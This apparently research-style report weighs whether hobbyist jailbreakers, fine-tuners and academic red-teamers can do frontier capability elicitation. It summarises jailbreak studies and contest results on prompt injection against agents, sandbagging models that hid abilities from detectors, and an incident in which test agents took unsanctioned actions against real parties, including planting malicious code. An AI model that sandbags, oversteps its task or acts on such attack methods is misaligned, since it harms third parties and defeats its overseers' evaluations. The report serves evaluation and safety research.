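# Independent jailbreakers and open-source fine-tuners as a source of elicitation skill outside AI labs

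## What elicitation is and why it matters who can do it

Elicitation means getting an AI model to perform as well as it can on a task. It is one step in a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do rather than what it will agree to do. AI companies and governments run these evaluations mainly to look for dangerous abilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, they usually test whether a model can help someone develop and deliver chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate sophisticated cyberattacks, or carry out AI research by itself.

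The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how developers set capability thresholds, add protections when a model crosses one, and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the testers do a poor job and the score comes out too low, the model appears to be under the threshold and nobody adds the protections.

People who have never worked for an AI developer also elicit and attack models, some for a living and some for fun. Whether they have the skill that capability tests require is disputed, and the answer affects who can staff the government bodies and independent organisations that test the most advanced ("frontier") models.

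### Why the result depends on the tester

The essay *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic AI risk, breaks a capability evaluation into four steps. Testers first choose a measure of harm, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model slips into a company's code. They then build a proxy task that resembles the harmful one, such as programming problems in which the model tries to plant backdoors despite monitoring. Next they push the model to do as well as it can on the proxy. Finally they extrapolate from the proxy to the original harm. The result is an upper bound, a number that the harm in actual use should not exceed.

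Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, and an estimate of the most a model can do is only as good as that work. Suppose two testers give the same model a hacking puzzle in which it must find a string of text hidden on a target computer. One tester types in the question, gets a wrong answer and records a failure. The other gives the model a command line, lets it read its own error messages and allows it twenty attempts, and the model finds the string. The first tester recorded the result accurately but still underestimated the model, a problem known as under-elicitation.

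If a model solves a puzzle without luck or leaked answers, it has shown that it can, and it hardly matters who ran the test. But a failure may reflect the tester's limits as well as the model's, so anyone who reads that a model "could not" do something has to ask who tried, with what tools, and for how long.

The gap can be large. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. The gap can also persist after a model's release. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, notes numerous cases in which people have drawn previously hidden abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. Outside teams have done this on several published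 tests of hacking ability.

Testers fall short partly because elicitation takes money and time. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) observes that elicitation often gets stronger with more resources. Its method for strong elicitation includes repeatedly finding and fixing the model's mistakes, and training the model further on correct examples whenever possible. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which UK AISI wrote after about a year of testing, describes tiers of tests that take longer as they go deeper. The lightest tier is automated and takes a few days, and the institute has low confidence that it reaches a model's most advanced abilities. Elicitation by hand for the particular model starts in the next tier, which takes one to two weeks, and the deepest tier can take several weeks. Even so, the institute judged that it had "a long way to go"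 before it could claim to be close to the most that a well-motivated actor could elicit.

### What a tester can change

The same document lists five methods that UK AISI uses to explore a model's abilities, and they call for different skills. Prompt engineering means designing the input, including the wording of the question and any documents or code that go with it. Testers can also adjust settings such as temperature, which controls how varied the model's output is. They can build a harness (UK AISI calls it scaffolding), which is the prompts, tools and control code around a model that let it work on a task. A language model only produces text on its own, but a harness lets it search the internet, manage files and work over its earlier output.

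Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions and answers from the field under test. Anyone with the hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model, because its developer has published the trained parameters for people to download, run and modify. Outsiders can fine-tune a closed model only through whatever service the company chooses to offer.

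The remaining method is breaking safeguards. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a deployed model from giving harmful help, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give that help anyway. UK AISI counts this as elicitation because a refusal hides what the model can do. Testers do not always need a jailbreak, because developers sometimes supply a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. UK AISI says that independent evaluators need such a model to evaluate well. How useful jailbreaking skill is in a capability test therefore depends partly on which versions of the model the developer agrees to share.

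### Three groups outside the labs

In this report, an independent practitioner is someone who elicits or attacks models without being employed by the company that built them. Hobbyist jailbreakers are the best known. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in the winter after ChatGPT's release, starting with those most active in online discussion of jailbreaks. Their jobs included associate professor, penetration tester, game designer, artist and "inventory at a weed farm". Some worked for Microsoft or Google, so amateurs and industry overlapped from the beginning.

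Open-weight fine-tuners train published models further for their own purposes and often release the results. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) advises auditors to develop their tests on open models and then apply them to closed ones, so fine-tuners' experience with open models could also prepare them to audit closed models.

Academic red-teamers deliberately attack models to find their weaknesses, and usually publish a paper describing the method and its success rate. Academic training doesn't guarantee good elicitation, though. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, checks whether papers disclose details such as tool use, scaffolding and prompting strategy. It concedes that researchers who disclose all of this may still make a model look substantially weaker than it is by prompting it badly.

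All three groups are possible recruits for testers, but they are also part of what testers have to anticipate. When a red team elicits a model's abilities to estimate misuse, the estimate holds only if the team is at least as capable as the people who might misuse the model. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled. No such team is more competent than the whole open-source community, but Redwood argues that the team can read whatever that community publishes and so keep pace with any lone attacker who does the same.

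### The view that elicitation is learned inside the labs

One side of the dispute holds that good elicitation comes from working beside the people who train the models. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) supports part of this view. It says "There is no substitute for internal model evaluation", because a company's own researchers know more about the model's design and have deeper access to it than an API (the interface through which outsiders send queries) allows. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that outside assessments complement internal ones but do not replace them, because "Internal teams possess deep knowledge of their systems".

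The Forum represents the developers and has an obvious interest in the answer. UK AISI, which doesn't represent them, also asked for regular technical discussions, including on elicitation techniques, with the company teams that have "most experience with evaluating" the model. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a report on how the US government could mobilise AI specialists in a crisis, also credits researchers at frontier companies with "practical experience with the cutting-edge systems".

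None of these sources claims that elicitation can be learned only inside a lab, and no named author seems to have defended that stronger claim in print. The argument for it would go roughly like this. Elicitation is partly a tacit skill. UK AISI describes it as "part science, part craft", with methods that often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) refers to the "art" of eliciting capabilities from new models and calls for outside auditors to have real experience with the most advanced ones. People learn a craft through practice and correction. Inside a lab, a practitioner can work with each new model before the public does, find out what kinds of task it was trained on, compare early versions with late ones, and ask a colleague whether a failure looks like a real limit or a badly built harness. An outsider gets only the finished model and has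 to guess, and by the time the guesses are good, the next model is out.

This is plausible, but much of it concerns information and access, which a company can hand over. For example, a company can easily explain the format in which a model learned to call its tools. Only the practised judgement of which failures are fixable would require something like an apprenticeship, and the published statements do not go that far. Working at a lab does not ensure thorough elicitation either. *AI companies should be safety testing the most capable versions of their models*, written by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies underestimate their own risks because they do not test versions of a model that have been specially trained for a dangerous task. This criticism is about how much elicitation companies choose to do, and it does not address how skilled their staff are.

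### The argument that testers can do without lab training

Those who think outsiders can do this work also make modest claims. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Artem Petrov and Dmitrii Volkov (2025) of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, propose paying competitors in open contests to get the most out of a model. They call this a possible "effective complement" to the in-house work that safety organisations typically do. In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI says the outside organisations it works with have "deep expertise in evaluations". The bluntest claim comes from a participant in the online discussion thread *Development and interpretation of evals is complicated*, who wrote that much progress in evaluations waits on fairly simple experiments and fast iteration, and that "the skill required is quite reachable for many people".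 The same participant admitted that the argument was not watertight.

Put together in its full form, the argument has four premises:

1. Some people outside the labs elicit very well.
2. What they do well is what capability tests need.
3. Their results hold up under the discipline of measurement.
4. Official testers can hire or commission them.

If all four are true, frontier testing does not require lab-trained staff.

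Each premise can fail independently of the others. An impressive jailbreak shows that an outsider has skill, but a tester who already has a helpful-only model may not need that skill. Someone else may get high scores from a model by tuning the harness on the same tasks later used in the test, which inflates the results; UK AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate for this reason. And a person with the right skill and habits may never be hired. LawAI warns that standard government hiring filters, which expect advanced degrees or long résumés, may overlook independent researchers. It also doubts that such researchers are uniquely suited to the work in many cases, calling those cases "likely the exception rather than the norm", though it was discussing crisis response, not routine testing.

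A team with one member who has worked at a lab and nine who have not would show that most testers can do without lab training, but not whether the team could. Even if elicitation does not require lab training, testers still depend on the companies for access to closed models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats freedom of judgement, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and lasting institutions as necessary for independent evaluation. In a 2025 international exercise on AI agents led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenyan researchers built new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis, but no document records Kenya running a model.

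Still, the dispute affects who can audit AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for private auditors, so that the public doesn't have to rely on companies "grading their own homework" or on governments alone to have the expertise. If people can learn elicitation only at the companies, those auditors will have to be current or former staff of the firms they audit, and LawAI points out that such people often hold stock or options. The pool of auditors is much larger if people can learn elicitation elsewhere.

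The clearest evidence would come from having outsiders and a developer's own staff work on the same model and tasks, with equal access and time. Otherwise, a difference between their scores could be due to a better interface, a bigger budget or three more weeks of work, rather than to where they learned elicitation.

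## Getting past refusals and getting a model's best performance: two different skills

A model can fail a test question by declining to answer or by answering wrongly. Refusal-bypassing is the skill of getting a model to attempt tasks its safeguards would otherwise stop. Capability elicitation is the skill of getting it to do as well as it can on the tasks it attempts. UK AISI counts both as elicitation, but they require different work, and many tests need only one.

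### A simple model of a test score

Let r be the share of tasks that the model refuses or that a filter blocks, and let a be the model's accuracy on the rest. If a refusal counts as a failure, the score S on the whole test is

S = (1 − r) × a

Suppose a model refuses 90% of the tasks and gets 80% of the others right, so it scores 8%. An outsider then finds a jailbreak that cuts refusals to 10%, but it disguises every question in long, confusing text, which lowers accuracy to 40%. The score is now 36%. If the developer provides a helpful-only version that refuses nothing and is equally capable, the score is 80%, and a better harness might raise it further (the 88% below is only an illustration).

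| What the tester uses | r | a | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | 90% | 80% | 8% |
| Deployed model with jailbreak | 10% | 40% | 36% |
| Helpful-only version | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Helpful-only version with better harness | 0% | 88% | 88% |

The jailbreaker has more than quadrupled the score but has still found less than half of what the model can do. More work on refusals would hardly help, because S can never be higher than a, and the jailbroken score would be only 40% even with no refusals left. The rest of the gap is due to accuracy, and closing it takes better prompts, better tools and a close reading of the model's mistakes.

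The formula simplifies a good deal. Testers can observe *a* only on the tasks the model attempts, so if it refuses mostly the hard ones, 80% overstates its ability and the helpful-only version would score lower. The formula also separates the effects of the two kinds of work, but one practitioner may be good at both. The experiments described next compare attacks, not practitioners, so they cannot show whether good jailbreakers tend to be good at the rest of elicitation.

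### Evidence that jailbreaks make answers worse

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) began *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* after failing to reproduce an earlier paper's claim that translating questions into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. When they tried it, most of the answers were vacuous or incoherent. The earlier paper had counted any answer that was not an explicit refusal as a success.

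They built a benchmark to do better. It has 313 forbidden requests, each specific enough that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. The grader is itself a language model. It checks whether the answer is a refusal, rates how specific and how convincing it is, and combines the three:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Both ratings run from 0 to 1, so this has the same form as S, with quality in place of accuracy. To check the grader, the researchers paid five people to rate responses and collected 1,361 scores. A grader that only searched for refusal phrases overrated the jailbreaks by 0.48 on average, compared with 0.01 for the StrongREJECT grader.

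The researchers then ran 37 jailbreaks against GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. Most scored well below their inventors' claims, but an attacker who picked the best of the 37 for each request would have scored at least 0.95 on every model.

A low score alone does not show that a jailbreak damages ability, because the model may still have been refusing. So Souly and colleagues ran two experiments that held refusals constant. They tested the jailbreaks on Dolphin, an open-weight model trained not to refuse, and on 171 harmless exam questions, which GPT-4o has no reason to refuse. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in ordinary models (lowering r) tended to produce the worst answers (lowering a).

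A specific and convincing answer can still be wrong, and for most harmful requests only an expert could tell. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by using questions with known answers. They took maths and biology questions that models normally answer and made the models refuse them. Sometimes they did this with a standing instruction, sometimes by fine-tuning the model on refusals, and sometimes by rewording the sums so that they were about bombs. Because they knew how well each model did without the refusals, they could work out how much a jailbreak cost:

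jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

They measured jailbroken accuracy only on the questions the model answered, so the tax depends only on a. In the worked example, it is (80 − 40) / 80, or 50%.

The team tested eight kinds of attack on three sizes of Llama 3.1 and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, though not every attack on every model. Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 93.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target answers, reduced that accuracy by up to 91%, leaving about one right answer in twelve. Some of the loss may come from rewriting that garbles the question, and the researchers also ran a variant in which the second model could change only the surrounding context. In another case, a jailbroken model wrote out detailed working for a problem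 about pay but answered 7, although it had found the correct answer, 20, in a harmless version of the same problem.

Other attacks largely preserved accuracy, including fine-tuning the refusals away and many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with example dialogues. The models therefore still had the ability, and attacks such as PAIR had interfered with it. An attack's success rate was a poor guide to how much it reduced accuracy. Many-shot jailbreaking worked on fewer than 20% of the biology questions in one setting, but the answers it produced were still good. PAIR got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time on a test where jailbreaks cut accuracy by up to 26%.

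Souly and colleagues name PAIR among the few jailbreaks that are "genuinely effective", but Nikolić and colleagues found it the most damaging to accuracy. The grading probably explains part of this difference, since a fluent wrong answer can be both specific and convincing. The tasks also differ, since repeating publicly available information takes less reasoning than a chain of arithmetic.

Several groups have since tried to grade jailbroken answers for correctness. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) proposes comparing each answer with a reference answer. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) split answers into steps, checked the steps against outside sources, and reclassified many apparent successes as invalid. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) checks graders against human annotators but avoids calling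 their agreement correctness, because the annotators may also be wrong. A jailbreaker's published success rate is weak evidence of the quality of the answers unless somebody has checked them.

### Newer models lose less

All of those models date from 2024 or earlier. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at Anthropic on five newer Claude models, using 28 jailbreaks and five multiple-choice tests, mostly on biology. Fifteen of the jailbreaks came from outsiders who submitted them to the company's bug bounty, which pays people for reporting weaknesses. Five more came from professional red-teamers at UK AISI and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

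The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. This seems to conflict with Nikolić and colleagues' earlier finding that larger Llama models did no better than small ones, but both results may hold if the loss depends on what an attack requires the model to do. Nineteen of Anthropic's 28 jailbreaks hide the question in a cipher that strong models read easily but weak models fail to decode. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues audited, successful decoding was closely associated with correct answers.

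But on a test about planning DNA cloning, jailbreaks still lowered Opus 4.6's score from 97.0% to an average of 73.2%, even at maximum effort. Zhu and colleagues also tried nine jailbreaks on an agentic test, in which a helpful-only Opus 4.6 carried out open-ended biology research with tools. Its score fell by 40% on average, from a baseline of 58.6%. They call this result preliminary because they had to adapt the jailbreaks to a long task, and a better attacker might have done so with less loss of performance. Still, official cyber tests also use agents, so this rough 40% figure may be a better guide to them than the 7.7%.

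Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an attack UK AISI announced in February 2026, nearly avoided the trade-off. It automatically searches for text that misleads the filter, without changing the question. On 25 harmful biology prompts it got past Anthropic's filters 92 to 100% of the time, and Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy on the multiple-choice tests. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable. Their conclusion is easier to believe because it is inconvenient for Anthropic. However, they tested only Anthropic's models and used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones.

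An attack this clean can recover nearly all of the accuracy the model had before the attack, but it does not raise that accuracy. The same experiment shows how much room for improvement there can be. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ordinary ways of asking each question, such as telling the model to explain its reasoning before it answers, and they also did this without a jailbreak. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort got 59.1% right when the prompt asked for an immediate answer and 92.4% with the best of the ten. The average jailbreak lowered its accuracy by only about five points on the same questions.

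A tester who could get past every filter but asked the science questions badly would have reported the model as more than a third weaker than it is. This comparison is somewhat extreme, since few competent testers would demand an immediate answer to a hard science question. On questions that mostly test recall, the best prompt added only 2.9 points. But no prompt was best in more than about a fifth of the combinations of model, test and jailbreak, so a tester who used the same one throughout would usually have scored a few points below the best result.

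### Why official testers can often skip the jailbreak

A tester with the developer's cooperation can bring r close to zero by asking for a helpful-only model or for permission to switch the filters off.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation of the latter kind in unusual detail, because it went wrong. In July 2026 the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent has to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, including 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute wanted to find out the most that the models could do, so it gave the agents open internet access and used its status as a "trusted testing partner" to switch off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. This meant nobody needed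 a jailbreak to get past the filters.

A model with its classifiers switched off can still refuse a request because of its training. OpenAI describes its cyber safeguards as layers: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and detection after the fact. UK AISI mentions only that the classifiers were switched off, so r may have been somewhat above zero in these runs. A helpful-only model also lacks the trained refusals, which is why Zhu and colleagues could use one to measure how jailbreaks affected an agent's work.

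In July, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs, including an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project. The institute gives several reasons, none of which involves refusals. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. The institute also had no live monitoring designed to watch the agents, and it had not told them to avoid deceiving people. A tester who has got past refusals still has to write tasks the model can solve, give it suitable tools and contain it while it tries hard, and practice at jailbreaking does not obviously prepare someone for any of these.

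Removing refusals can change other behaviour as well, so r and a are not perfectly separate even here. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) tested open-weight Gemma and Qwen models after an edit that suppresses refusals. When given the same evidence and asked to bet on a market, the edited models bet on the upside 7.4 to 12.2 percentage points more often than the originals. The edit made Gemma less confident and Qwen more confident. None of the models, edited or not, did better than a coin flip at this task, so the experiment shows a change in leaning but is little evidence about ability. Developers also have other ways to make a helpful-only model, but a careful tester would still check that the version under test does as well as the released one on harmless tasks.

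A tester without the developer's cooperation can test only the deployed model. On dangerous subjects, the tester must find a jailbreak and accept any loss of accuracy it causes, so the result may fall well short of what the model can do. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to versions without refusals, so that researchers can measure this loss on tasks that really are harmful.

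### When getting past refusals is the job

Official testers also examine the safeguards themselves. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has one chapter on capabilities and another on safeguards. A helpful-only model can't be used to test safeguards against jailbreaking, because it has no refusals to get past. Testers have to attack the version of the model that the public will use, which requires skill at jailbreaking.

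UK AISI tested both the capabilities and the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. The institute's red-teamers also found a universal jailbreak, one that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. This took them six hours of expert work, according to the news report *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time the red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, though they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

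So testers can do without jailbreakers for capability tests if they have good access to the model, but not for tests of safeguards. An institute that runs both kinds of test needs both skills, though not necessarily in the same person. UK AISI has a red team for misuse.

People who test safeguards also need to measure accuracy. Safeguards lower an attacker's score from the helpful-only score to the jailbroken score, which in the worked example is a drop from 80% to 36%, or 44 points. A red-teamer who counted only refusals would report that the jailbreak works 90% of the time, and the safeguards would look almost worthless. Suppose the same jailbreak reduces a newer model's accuracy by 7.7%, the average that Zhu and colleagues found for Opus 4.6, instead of by half, as it did for the older model. The jailbroken score rises to about 66%, and the drop shrinks to 14 points. The refusal rate is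 the same for both models, so a red-teamer would miss this change without measuring the quality of the answers.

### Two cases that strain the distinction

A model may underperform without refusing. Researchers call this sandbagging when the model holds back during a test. In the formula, sandbagging appears as low accuracy (a) with r at zero, because the model attempts every task. But the cause resembles that of a refusal, since the model has the ability and does not use it.

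For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team at UK AISI fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those models with ten detection methods. The second team could not reliably distinguish them from honest models. Methods based only on the models' answers failed because the underperforming models imitated a weaker model well. A jailbreaker who gets a refusal knows that something is blocking the answer, but a tester in this situation sees only ordinary wrong answers. Fine-tuning can sometimes recover the hidden ability, but the tester first needs a reason to suspect it exists.

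These models were artificial, and deliberate underperformance in real tests may be rare. *White Box Control at UK AISI*, by Bloom, Taylor and colleagues, reports that a check of UK AISI's past test runs found no evidence of sandbagging but did find some "soft refusals", in which a model holds back without plainly declining. These are hard to count. Suppose a model gets 60 tasks out of 100 right, makes 10 honest mistakes, refuses 20 tasks outright and softly refuses 10. If the grader counts the soft refusals as refusals, r is 30% and a is 86%. If the grader counts them as wrong answers, r is 20% and a is 75%. The score is 60% either way, but a tester using the first count would look for a helpful-only version of the model, while one using the second would look for a better harness. The tester has to read the transcripts to tell which count is right.

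Persona prompts raise a different difficulty because they can change r and a together. Zhu and colleagues used personas for both purposes. One of their ten ordinary ways of asking a question tells the model it is an expert in the relevant field, and seven of their 28 jailbreaks rely partly on a persona.

Suppose a model refuses half the tasks and gets 60% of the others right, for a score of 30%. A persona prompt then cuts refusals to 20% and raises accuracy on the remaining tasks to 66%, which brings the score to about 53%. Most of that gain comes from fewer refusals, since the score would have reached 48% even if accuracy hadn't changed. A capability tester using the same prompt on a helpful-only version would gain only six points, from 60% to 66%.

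A single prompt can therefore both get past refusals and improve a model's answers. Testers can separate the two effects by trying the persona on a helpful-only model, or on harmless questions of similar difficulty, as Souly and colleagues did with their exam questions. Without such a check, testers can't tell whether a jump from 30% to 53% reflects the prompt writer's skill at getting past refusals, at getting better answers, or both.

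## Hobbyist jailbreakers: how they learn and how good they are

Only someone who can get past refusals can test a deployed model's safeguards, and hobbyists were doing this in public before most AI companies had teams for it. The evidence on how good they are comes from interviews, contests with cash prizes, and one bulk test of attacks collected online. The results at first seem to conflict, because participants in one contest broke every model on every task, while the attacks collected online worked about 2% of the time.

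### Trial, error and copying

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 early jailbreakers in December 2022 and January 2023 and found no usual route into jailbreaking. Eight had a PhD, and two had no education beyond high school. Most attacked models in their own time because they were curious or enjoyed it. They disagreed on what to call it, with six calling it prompt engineering, four calling it red teaming, and others suggesting alchemy or spellcasting.

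The interviewees learned mostly by trying things. One described "a sort of a trance state of trial and error" that could last an hour or two. Apart from the professionals in the group, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. Inie and colleagues call this attitude an "alchemist mindset", meaning that people tried combinations and watched what happened without needing an explanation. One interviewee said he had more of a "pile of powders and potions" than a "toolbox", because people know what a tool is for.

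Practice gave the jailbreakers a skill that they found hard to put into words. One interviewee said that much of it came down to "snap judgments about what techniques will work". This bears on the argument that elicitation is a craft people pick up inside AI companies, because the jailbreakers acquired a similarly tacit craft with only public access to the models. But they had mostly practised getting past refusals, so their example doesn't settle whether the rest of elicitation can be learned in the same way.

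Jailbreakers also learned from each other. They posted screenshots on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, and others copied the ideas, changed them and posted the results. One interviewee guessed that "at most like a dozen people on Twitter" were really active, and compared their group chats to improvised comedy. Professionals drew on the same material. A member of one company's red team recalled starting from an academic framework, then going "back to square one" once the output was text and doing what Twitter users were already doing.

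Beginners could have some success quickly. Inie and colleagues cite a user study by Yu and colleagues in which 92 people from different backgrounds tried to jailbreak models. People without special training managed it, though those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often.

Inie and colleagues compiled 12 strategies and 35 techniques from the interviews, in five groups. Some techniques change the language of a request, for instance by putting it into code. Others use the ways people persuade each other, invent a world with different rules, or turn the request into fiction. The last group consists of tricks such as starting a new conversation or adjusting the model's settings.

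Several of these techniques, such as giving the model examples and writing in clear, formal language, can also improve its answers to questions it would not have refused. One interviewee described reading the output, looking for problems and revising the instructions to fix each one. Capability testers do much the same when a model fails a task, so at least some jailbreakers were learning elicitation skills that apply beyond jailbreaking.

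Other habits would make for poor testing. Most interviewees had no organised way of recording their prompts or the model's answers, though many thought they should have one. Some were more systematic, including one who scored models in a spreadsheet. A tester who reports that a model "could not" do something needs a record of what she tried so that others can judge how thorough she was. The hobbyists also tended to judge success by whether the model obeyed, but the StrongREJECT experiments showed that a model can obey and still give a useless answer.

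The interviews are good evidence of how skilled jailbreakers describe their learning, but poor evidence of how many people can learn to jailbreak. Inie and colleagues recruited from among the most active jailbreakers and people they suggested, so the sample would miss those who tried briefly and gave up. The researchers did not set a common task or score the interviewees, and they mostly avoided counting how many held each view because they wanted to map the range of practice. One interviewee later joined the research team and helped analyse the interviews. Another could not remember a model that he and his colleagues had failed to break, but this may reflect how weak the models of early 2023 were. Many of the techniques in the study have since stopped working on the most popular models.

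### Where jailbreakers gather

Jailbreakers are now a much larger group than the dozen people on Twitter. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* describes a 2026 study that Ryan Aliapoulios wrote for Open Measures, a company that tracks online threats. He says that jailbreaking used to be "a niche community interest" and that different platforms now serve different purposes. People discover techniques on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell the results on Telegram. They use X, formerly Twitter, for promotion, though Aliapoulios called his reading of X "more a subjective interpretation than a data one".

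Hobbyists and criminals therefore use some of the same places, and probably some of the same techniques. It is much less clear how much the two groups overlap. IT Brew groups "AI jailbreakers and other attackers" together and doesn't estimate how many jailbreakers commit crimes. The groups are hard to tell apart partly because breaking a company's usage rules can be legal. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed all denied any interest in doing harm, but the researchers acknowledge that interviewees would be unlikely to admit such an interest.

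The best-known hobbyist is anonymous and goes by Pliny the Prompter or Pliny the Liberator. According to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, OpenAI introduced GPT-4o at around 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and Pliny posted a jailbreak for it on X at 2:29 p.m. Until OpenAI blocked the prompt, anyone could paste it into ChatGPT. Because one skilled person can supply jailbreaks to many unskilled people, it is hard to judge a community's skill from the number of people who have jailbroken a model.

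Pliny jailbroke GPT-4o quickly, in four hours. A capability tester would also want to know whether the model answered hard questions as well with the jailbreak prompt as without it, which the time doesn't show. The four hours also aren't comparable to the six that UK AISI's experts needed for GPT-5.5 two years later, because the experts wanted a universal jailbreak and faced stronger safeguards.

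Much of the activity now takes place in organised contests. Gray Swan, a security company founded by two Carnegie Mellon University professors, opened a platform called the Arena in September 2024, where people compete for money by getting AI models to break their rules. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) puts the community at about 15,000, based on participation in its Discord channel. Forbes' profile of the company, *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, describes the same 15,000 as security experts, which is generous, since people don't have to be experts to take part in a Discord channel. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne.

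Forbes also interviewed a more typical recruit, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard. He started jailbreaking because he found it funny to watch models fail. In almost a year, he took part in more than 1,000 challenges and won $10,000. Regulars on the Arena get a steady supply of set tasks and find out at once whether an attack has worked. Both should make learning easier than it was for the interviewees of 2022, who had to invent their own goals and judge whether they had reached them.

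### What the contests measured

In HackAPrompt, an early contest that Schulhoff and colleagues described in 2023, entrants almost always had the narrow goal of making a model print one fixed sentence. The ten levels had different obstacles, such as filters on the input. Inie and colleagues wonder whether this goal influenced the strategies people chose. The quality of an answer hardly mattered, because any model that can write at all can print a sentence.

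The Arena contest of 8 March to 6 April 2025 was more demanding. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper by researchers at Gray Swan, UK AISI and elsewhere, describes it as the largest public red-teaming competition up to then. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models, without being told which model they faced. Each of the 44 scenarios had simulated tools, a set of rules and a harmful result that the attacker had to bring about. In one, the attacker had to get a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records, and in another, to get a shopping agent to buy a gun for a 14-year-old user whose age it had been given. An automated judge ruled on each attempt, and staff of the British and American government institutes heard appeals.

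Participants could attack an agent directly by chatting with it, or use indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the agent will read during its work, such as a web page or an email. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Attacks succeeded repeatedly against every model in every category of behaviour the contest targeted.

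The researchers then selected up to five of the best attacks for each pairing of a model with a scenario. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, they collected 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840, so the crowd had found about five good attacks for nearly every pairing, including those with the most resistant models. When the researchers replayed the collection against 19 models, a single attack per scenario produced a violation in 20 to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. Ten attacks per scenario brought most models close to 100%. Two of the 19, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the contest.

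This is strong evidence of what 2,000 motivated people can do in a month with quick feedback, but weaker evidence about any one of them. The average participant made about 900 attempts and had about 31 successes, but the totals don't show how unevenly the successes were distributed. If all 2,000 were equally skilled and made 900 attempts each, with an independent 3.4% chance of success each time, the luckiest would have about 50 successes. A participant with several hundred would need another explanation, such as greater skill, longer hours or a reusable attack.

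One reusable template, into which an attacker could insert almost any harmful request, worked for 58% of the target behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. So the 62,000 successes include a good deal of repetition. The researchers warn that the success rate against OpenAI's o3 may be too high because the model was added late in the contest. Participants had presumably built up a stock of attacks by then and learned more about what worked. If so, part of what looks like individual talent in a contest is knowledge that a newcomer could acquire in a few weeks.

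### What happens to attacks people post online

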